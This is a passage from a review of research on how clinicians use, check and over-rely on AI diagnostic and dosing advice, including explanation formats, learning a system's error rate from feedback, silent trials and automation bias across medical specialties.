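The chain-of-thought group did best overall, 7.2 points ahead of the standard group. Part of that lead may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned first. On the comparable cases, the chain-of-thought group had no significant advantage. But that analysis leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, and the group stayed ahead in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

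Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with a differential diagnosis, which lists five possibilities. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list of five looks complete. They gave the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the standard output, so the reasoning didn't help them reject wrong diagnoses more often than the standard output did. These percentages come from only four wrong diagnoses in one group and five in the other.

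Every wrong chain-of-thought diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, so radiologists who checked the reasoning could have found a flaw. But they seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When the diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was not. Some of them would have reached the same diagnosis alone, but the experiment did not record their first opinions, so it can't show how many.

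### Faulty explanations of insulin doses

He and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the explanation was bad but the advice stayed the same. Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 patients without help, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The researchers measured how far each choice was from the dose three specialists had agreed on.

| Help | Average error (units) | Confidence (1–10) |
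|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from first to last was significant, but the change from the AI dose to the explained dose was not. Only junior clinicians improved significantly. Practice may account for some of the gain, since the clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart.

For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations so that they attributed contributions to the wrong features, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank or reversed, most of all among junior clinicians. The explanations clearly influenced decisions, and the least experienced clinicians were the worst at recognising a bad one. The experiment can't show whether a good explanation would have helped clinicians reject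 a bad dose, because the AI's dose had not changed.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Explanations have had more success in dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations added (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

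Other positive results are harder to attribute to the explanations. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps, but they were looking at the same scans for the second time. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) found that 121 clinicians diagnosed strep throat better with explained AI advice than with a standard clinical score. But no group saw the advice without supporting information, and the researchers had written the advice themselves so that it was always right.

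Similar past cases may be more useful than heat maps. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study of 16 clinicians in which seeing such cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another study, ten clinicians became more accurate when the software showed arguments both for and against a diagnosis. These two small studies were the ones with clearly positive safety results.

Explanations have a stronger record as a tool for developers. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to find that their COVID-19 models responded to laterality markers. They could look for a pattern across many images and test it with an experiment, which a doctor with one patient cannot do. Afroogh and colleagues reject explanations as a basis for users' trust but accept that they help developers find faults.

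### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason why explanations so often disappoint. It argues that an explanation improves on the AI's advice only if it lets the person verify the answer with less effort than working it out alone. A route drawn through a maze does this, because following the line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less time than finding the way out.

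Much of the evidence fits this argument. A heat map over a brain tumour doesn't save neurosurgeons any work, because they still have to interpret the scan to confirm the grade. A paragraph about a CT image doesn't save radiologists work either, because they can check it only by reading the image. The dermatology result is also compatible if the explanations named visible features that a dermatologist could quickly look for in the lesion.

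The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues shows that a quick check isn't enough. Clinicians can see in seconds that a highlighted bone is not part of the lung, but they did little better with that information. The check exposed a bad reason without supplying the right diagnosis, so clinicians still had the harder task of making the diagnosis themselves. The insulin study raises another difficulty. Junior clinicians have the most to gain from an easier check, because working out a dose alone is hardest for them, but they also need enough knowledge to carry out the check.

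The radiology experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim. The chain-of-thought group improved without becoming better than the standard group at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A persuasive explanation can raise average accuracy as long as the system is usually right when it and the doctor disagree. In the earlier example of 100 X-rays, the software was right on 20 of the 30 that the doctor disputed. If an explanation persuaded the doctor to switch on six more of those, regardless of whether the software was right, it would on average correct four wrong answers and make two correct ones wrong. The claim therefore seems right about catching errors but too strong about overall accuracy. Such persuasion does harm when the model is wrong in most of the disputed cases, as it might be at a new hospital.

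The most direct test comes from outside medicine. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes and of the explanations, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. None of the medical experiments above varied how hard it was to check the AI's answer, so the difficulty of checking remains one of several plausible reasons for their results.

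## Why experience teaches clinicians little about a model's accuracy

Confidence scores and explanations miss many errors, and daily use of a system is also a limited guide to how far to trust it. Clinicians have to estimate its error rate from the cases in which they find out whether it was right. In medicine, these cases accumulate slowly and are often unrepresentative.

### How many checked cases it takes

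Suppose a doctor has checked 30 of a system's answers and found no errors. If the true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is:

chance of no errors in n cases = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases, the chance that a doctor sees no errors in 30 cases is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A doctor who has seen no errors in 30 cases can therefore rule out error rates above about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not much lower ones. A system that is wrong in 5% of cases would still make no errors in 30 cases about a fifth of the time. As a rule of thumb, the highest error rate compatible with seeing no errors is 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out error rates above 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

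Distinguishing a good system from a slightly worse one takes longer. If a vendor claims an accuracy of 95% and the doctor wants to find out whether it is really 90%, the number of checked cases needed is:

n = [1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)]² / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 185

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lower accuracy. In 185 cases, the doctor would expect about 9 errors from the better system and 18 or 19 from the worse one. Clinicians don't run this test on the ward, but an impression formed from the same cases can't be more precise than the test.

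To estimate how long this takes, we can use a plausible rate of checked cases from TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in two years at five hospitals, and that clinicians recorded a verdict on 89% of them. That is about 54 verdicts a week at each hospital. If 25 doctors at each hospital share these equally, each checks about two a week.

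| Checked cases per week | Weeks to reach 30 | Weeks to reach 185 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 185 |
| 2 | 15 | 93 |
| 5 | 6 | 37 |
| 54 (the whole hospital) | less than 1 | 3.4 |

At two a week, the doctor needs nearly two years. Even this estimate is too low, because a recorded verdict is a clinician's opinion that the patient has sepsis, and that opinion may be wrong.

After those two years the doctor would know only the system's average accuracy, which doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose the system does badly on patients with kidney disease, who make up 5% of cases. The 185 cases would include about nine of these patients, and the doctor would have to think to look at those separately.

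### Learning when every answer is checked

Experiments can remove the wait by telling people straight away whether the AI was right, and people do learn under these conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 members of the public a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback, 50 times in a row. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence score meant. The table shows how often their judgements were correct.

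| Confidence score | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for an overconfident or underconfident AI within minutes. The reversed score was much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw it never learned to use it.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. A person estimates the chance that the AI is right from its stated confidence, using a baseline level of trust and a weight for the confidence score. After each trial, the baseline and the weight change in proportion to the surprise, which is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the estimated chance. If the person estimated an 80% chance, the surprise is 0.2 when the AI is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, so at the same learning rate an error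 shifts trust four times as much as a success.

The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in a session that typically lasted nine minutes. A doctor who checks two cases a week from a system with 95% accuracy will see, on average, one error every ten weeks. The experiment's confidence score was also unusually informative, since an ideal observer could have used it to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. By contrast, the brain-scan network described earlier was highly confident in most of its errors, so practice would not teach a radiologist to recognise those errors from the score.

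Other experiments with prompt feedback give mixed results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared these estimates with a benchmark:

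expected accuracy = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the person's first estimate, S is the number of observed cases that this estimate counts as, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers the AI has given so far. A person who starts at 90% with S = 10 should move to about 91% after one correct answer, or to about 82% after one wrong answer.

Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be due to people rounding their answers rather than failing to learn. In the example, a correct answer justifies a change of less than one percentage point, which few people would report.

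Clinicians showed little sign of learning in a comparable test. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases each, with feedback and points after every decision. The AI was right in only 10 of the 21. Trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the session, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases.

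After four correct recommendations, the AI gave its first wrong one, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted 51% of the wrong recommendations that followed, even though they now knew that the AI made mistakes. This doesn't prove that the feedback had no effect, because the later cases may have been harder and no group worked without feedback. But if clinicians had learned to expect errors from a system that was wrong more than half the time, acceptance should probably have fallen.

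### Physicians and a meaningless label

The most direct evidence on physicians comes from *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which reports two online experiments with 223 physicians. In the first, 105 physicians imagined treating 60 patients for a fictitious disease with a drug still under development. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient recovered.

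The labels were unrelated to who benefited, so in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

In the second experiment, 118 other physicians rated a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

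| Experiment | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Less sensitive | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Less sensitive | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments and came to believe that the drug worked better in the group where the AI had predicted it would. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. After seeing all the outcomes, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint.

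The participants' own choices limited what they could learn. In the first experiment, they treated an average of 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive. That left three untreated patients for comparison, far too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug.

This doesn't explain the second experiment, where physicians treated about 11 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive and left 19 untreated, which gave them a reasonable comparison. Chance would have made the drug look helpful to some physicians and harmful to others. Because the scale had no negative ratings, the average would have been somewhat above zero, but far below 47. Physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and paid too little attention to the untreated ones. The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive fit this explanation. In both experiments they were close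 to 70, as was the percentage of treated patients who recovered.

The task was artificial, and Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. Physicians knew nothing about the disease, or about the patients beyond the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, so trusting the labels at first was sensible. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. Neither experiment had a group with no labels or with labels from a human expert. An earlier version with members of the public had similar results without attributing the labels to AI, so the problem may lie with labels in general.

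In one respect the task was easier than real practice, because physicians learned every patient's outcome immediately.

### What spoils feedback on a ward

An emergency doctor who sends a patient home on a model's advice may never learn what happened next. In interviews for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, emergency clinicians said that information about patients' later outcomes was mostly unavailable and, when it reached them, mostly bad. Some kept their own lists of patients to look up when they had time. A clinician in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often got no feedback unless the patient came back.

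A good model can look poor if doctors hear about a larger share of its errors than of its correct predictions. Suppose a model classifies 100 patients as safe to send home, and is right for 95 of them. If the doctor later learns what happened to four of the five who were ill and four of the 95 who were well, the model will seem to be right half the time.

Selective investigation can instead make a model seem more sensitive than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model alerted staff to 40 of the 50 who were ill, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose doctors investigate everyone with an alert but few of the others, and so find only two of the ten ill patients the model missed. They will know of 42 ill patients, 40 of whom had an alert, and will put the sensitivity at 95%.

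Treatment can also change the outcome that would have shown whether an alert was right. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, and prompt treatment prevents it, the alert looks false. If this happens for half of the 40 ill patients with an alert, only 20 of the 135 alerts will look correct, or 15% instead of 30%. The doctor can't tell a patient whom treatment saved from one who was never in danger. This problem doesn't affect a model that detects fractures, because treating a broken bone doesn't change whether it was broken at the time of the X-ray.

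In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect. The better a model was at preventing the outcome it predicted, the worse its measured performance became, although its real accuracy stayed the same. When the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low. The tests and antibiotics that sepsis alerts prompt can also bias the figures upward.

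The model or the patients may also change before the doctor has checked enough cases to judge the model's accuracy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* mentions a COVID-19 model whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during 19 weeks of use. A doctor who checks two cases a week would check only 38 in that time. To detect that an update had lowered a system's accuracy from 95% to 90%, the doctor would need to check about 435 cases before the update and 435 after it, because the doctor has to estimate both accuracies from experience. At two cases a week, each set of 435 would take more than four years.

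Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in three experiments that people who knew nothing about a model's performance decided how much to rely on it by how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This is a reasonable guide if the person is nearly always right in such cases, but it counts against a model that corrects the person's confident mistakes. Suppose a doctor feels sure of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and is right about 95. A model that is right about 98, including the five the doctor got wrong, will agree with the doctor only 93 times. A less accurate model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the doctor will agree all 100 times.

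### How clinicians came to trust a sepsis system

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed American hospital. These clinicians felt they had learned a good deal about the system by watching how it behaved with different types of patient. Most could not explain how it differed from the simpler, rule-based alert it had replaced, and they did not think understanding its logic in a particular case would change their decisions.

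This is consistent with the sample-size calculations, because the clinicians were judging a much larger difference. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Studies at other hospitals found sepsis in fewer than 20% of patients flagged by rules like the old ones. By the same formula, telling 38% from 20% takes about 44 checked alerts, or 22 weeks at two a week. Six months of use was therefore about enough to notice that TREWS was better than its predecessor, but not to notice a small decline in its accuracy.

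TREWS was also easier to check than many systems. At the clinicians' request, its developers had delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor could go to the bedside and look for evidence of sepsis. Henry and colleagues suggest that clinicians may reject earlier warnings, and lose trust in the system, because they can't yet verify them. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some clinicians mentioned a trial, and others mentioned seeing a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. A case like that would be memorable, but clinicians could learn very little from it about how often early alerts are right.

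Much of the clinicians' trust came from other people. Many used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had read how its developers validated it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own. If they do, the study may be a better basis for trust than personal experience, because it can include thousands of patients. A colleague's endorsement is worth less if it rests on the same few dozen cases.

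The interviews show how clinicians explained their trust, but not whether that trust matched the system's accuracy. They also come from one hospital, where the system was popular and staff could question its developers and ask for changes. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not be typical.

### What a hospital can learn by pooling cases

By combining its clinicians' cases, a hospital can collect as many in a month as one doctor does in two years. It can start before anyone acts on the model's output by running a silent trial, in which the software stores its predictions without showing them to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long heart patients will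 stay. The software stored a prediction for each of the 1,052 admissions, and researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays. If a model is right 90% of the time, that many cases are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points.

Predictions that are hidden from clinicians can't prompt treatment that changes the outcome. A recent British example is *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, in which an AI system read chest X-rays in the National Health Service while its results were hidden from radiologists. The researchers later reviewed the results and used them to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documentation.

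Silent trials don't correct a poor definition of the outcome. *The silent trial* tested a model that looks for obstructed kidneys on ultrasound, and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. Surgeons differ in when they operate, and patients differ in whether they agree to surgery, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been differences of opinion. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found large differences in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

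Once clinicians can see the output, the hospital faces the same distorted feedback as the individual doctor, but it has more ways to correct it. It could withhold the output for randomly chosen patients, although this becomes hard to justify once the system is part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation instead:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in outcome rate due to the model / share of patients with an alert)

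In the example above, 14.8% of alerts looked correct. Treatment prompted by the model had prevented the outcome in 20 of 1,000 patients, lowering its rate by 0.02, and 13.5% of patients had an alert. The calculation gives 0.148 + 0.02/0.135, or about 30%, which is the true share of correct alerts. To know that the model prevented 20 cases, the hospital has to estimate how well the treatment works from records in which doctors chose whom to treat, and an unrecorded reason for their choices can bias the estimate. The method also assumes a single prediction per patient or visit, so it doesn't suit sepsis software that updates its score every 15 minutes.

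*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of American hospitals in which only 58.1% monitored their AI systems after introducing them in 2024, and most of the hospitals that did had no continuous check for changes in performance.

Pooled records also let a hospital examine groups of patients that no single doctor sees often enough, but rare groups still take a long time to assess. At 54 checked alerts a week, a hospital would need about 68 weeks to collect 185 cases from a group that accounts for 5% of alerts. Several hospitals together could collect that many sooner, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* has tested a shared monitoring service in simulation. But accuracy differs between hospitals, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model, so a pooled figure may not be right for any one of them.

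## What clinicians do when the advice is wrong

Clinicians who can't learn a system's error rate from experience have to recognise its mistakes one at a time. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues followed labels that carried no information, but these physicians knew nothing else about the patients. Other experiments give clinicians an X-ray, a medical history or a simulated patient, so they have a chance to notice when the advice is wrong. They often follow it anyway, although the rate varies widely and they would have made some of the errors alone.

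### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and chest X-rays

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide on next steps such as a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category.

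| Radiologists | Number | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that the system had labelled wrongly. But none of the groups followed the system blindly, since they also rejected about a fifth of its correct suggestions. A wrong category doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The main limitation is that the radiologists had suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors they would have made without advice.

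In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether physicians treat wrong advice differently when they think it comes from a machine. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight cases, chosen at random. The same X-ray therefore came with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, which rules out image difficulty as an explanation for the results.

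The 138 radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. For the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, the difference was about 38 points. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but it affected their diagnoses just as much.

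Two cases with wrong advice per physician are too few to identify who is most easily misled. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases and 28% got both right. Chance would produce almost the same split. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of an error on each case, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. The results therefore don't establish that some physicians are gullible and others critical.

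### Physicians trained to use AI

Training clinicians to use AI does not reliably prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with the usual reference sources and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

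Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with unaltered advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with unaltered advice.

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 points, twice the overall difference. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course gave any protection. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

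### Errors clinicians would have made alone

A clinician can give the same wrong answer as the software without copying it, because a faint or misleading sign can mislead both. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear disease from 21 images, first alone and then with advice that was wrong for three of them. Even before they saw the advice, they were less accurate on those three images than on the others. The gap widened once they had the advice, but the second-round results alone would overstate how much of it the advice caused.

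Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often doctors and software independently make the same mistake. Thirteen family doctors in the Madrid health service held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it generated diagnoses but did not show them to the doctor. The researchers planted no errors, but the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations.

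When doctors could see the assistant's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was hidden, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%), so more than two-thirds of the matching errors would probably have happened without the assistant. After statistical adjustment, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8). The study was too small to show whether the assistant misled doctors often or hardly at all. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

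Researchers can also separate the errors clinicians copy from an AI from those they make on their own by recording each clinician's answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first answer at a rate of 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% that the researchers cite from other medical fields. That rate is far lower than the error rates in the mammography experiment, partly because it excludes answers the experts had already got wrong alone.

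When the answer is a number, advice can also shift it without replacing it. A common measure of this shift is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A pathologist who first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model of this kind of averaging and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

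Averaging two independent estimates is reasonable when they are about equally good, because their errors partly cancel out. But if the AI's estimate is badly wrong, the pathologist's final estimate takes on half of that error. Time pressure increased the AI's influence. When experts abandoned correct answers under time pressure, their final estimates were further from the truth, although they didn't abandon correct answers more often.

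### Experiments in which physicians resisted

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that physicians rejected most of an AI's unsafe advice. The researchers set up a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a colleague playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six patients with sepsis, and for two of them the AI recommended an unsafe dose of fluid or of a blood-pressure drug. When asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose, the physicians said yes for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The rate for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. When the nurse argued against a physician's decision, the physician changed the dose only 5% of the time.

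The study's conditions made the errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians had no time limit and had already chosen a dose themselves. Being asked whether they would stop the AI's dose may also have prompted them to look for a danger. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped.

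The physicians' own prescriptions are less reassuring. The weight of advice, which measures how far they moved their doses towards the recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician can refuse to let a machine give an extreme dose and still move partway towards it. Eye-tracking data, available for half of the physicians, suggest that they recognised the danger mainly from the recommendation itself. They looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones, but did not check the monitor or the patient's chart more often.

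A trial with real patients found no sign that specialists copied an AI's report into their notes. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment. The chatbot wrote a report with a medical history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests, and the specialist spent about 15 seconds reading it. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the specialists' notes on these patients from notes on patients who had not used the chatbot.

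This is weak evidence of how the specialists would have handled wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and they displayed the report on the patient's phone to prevent copying. Where the notes contained a diagnosis, it usually agreed with the chatbot's, so a specialist who adopted the chatbot's diagnosis would often have written the same note anyway. A few wrong diagnoses copied from the reports would hardly have changed the overall pattern of the notes.

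### What makes wrong advice easier to reject

The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a single cause. One plausible factor is how obvious the danger is. A dose that would harm any patient in that condition stands out, whereas a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia is credible when the patient is struggling to breathe. The biased model that Jabbour and colleagues tested made this kind of credible error.

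The difficulty of the case also matters. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians' diagnostic accuracy differed greatly between right and wrong advice in two cases where the abnormality was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that X-ray readers often overlook. A physician who doesn't check there will see nothing that contradicts the advice.

Advice on hard cases can also do the most good. In the voice-assistant study, which counted an answer as correct if any of the doctor's three diagnoses was right, the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Doctors who already know the answer can gain little from a suggestion and may be misled by it. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well doctors had done on them without the assistant. Some cases will have looked hard only because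 those doctors happened to do badly, which made the assistant seem more helpful on them than it was. The true difference in the assistant's effect between easy and hard cases is therefore probably smaller.

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but not always. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. Of the scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when they worked without AI, but only 23% when they could see the finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

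In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years recommended the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Those in their fourth or fifth year scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

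These senior residents resisted wrong advice better than the radiologists with more than 15 years of experience in the mammography study, probably in part because the residents had an easier task. The text described the abnormality, so they didn't have to find it themselves, and the wrong risk estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. Experience seems to protect clinicians when it lets them reach the answer without help. Gaube and colleagues found that no characteristic they measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice.

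Whether clinicians see the advice before or after making their own judgment may also matter. Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians who see a diagnosis first may look for signs that confirm it instead of examining the whole image. The pathologists and intensive-care physicians gave their own answers first, and wrong advice reversed relatively few of their decisions. This fits the explanation, but the studies also differed in their tasks and in how errors were measured. None of them gave the same kind of clinician the same cases in both orders.

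### Confidence in wrong answers

Clinicians catch some of their own errors because they feel unsure and look again, order a test or ask a colleague. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, even when they had been given wrong advice. AI can make this doubt a weaker warning of error by making people more confident whether or not they are right.

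Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, asked six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay on X-rays. The participants assessed 369 tooth surfaces unaided and, at least four weeks later, again with software that marked suspected decay. Every group was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when working unaided. With the software, confidence rose in correct and wrong answers alike. The difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers shrank among students and general dentists but remained clearer among radiologists.

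Losing doubt about a wrong answer matters if a clinician uses doubt to decide what to check. Suppose a dentist gives 20 wrong answers, feels unsure about 12 and rechecks those. If the software's agreement removes the doubt about six of the 12, rechecking can correct at most six errors instead of 12.

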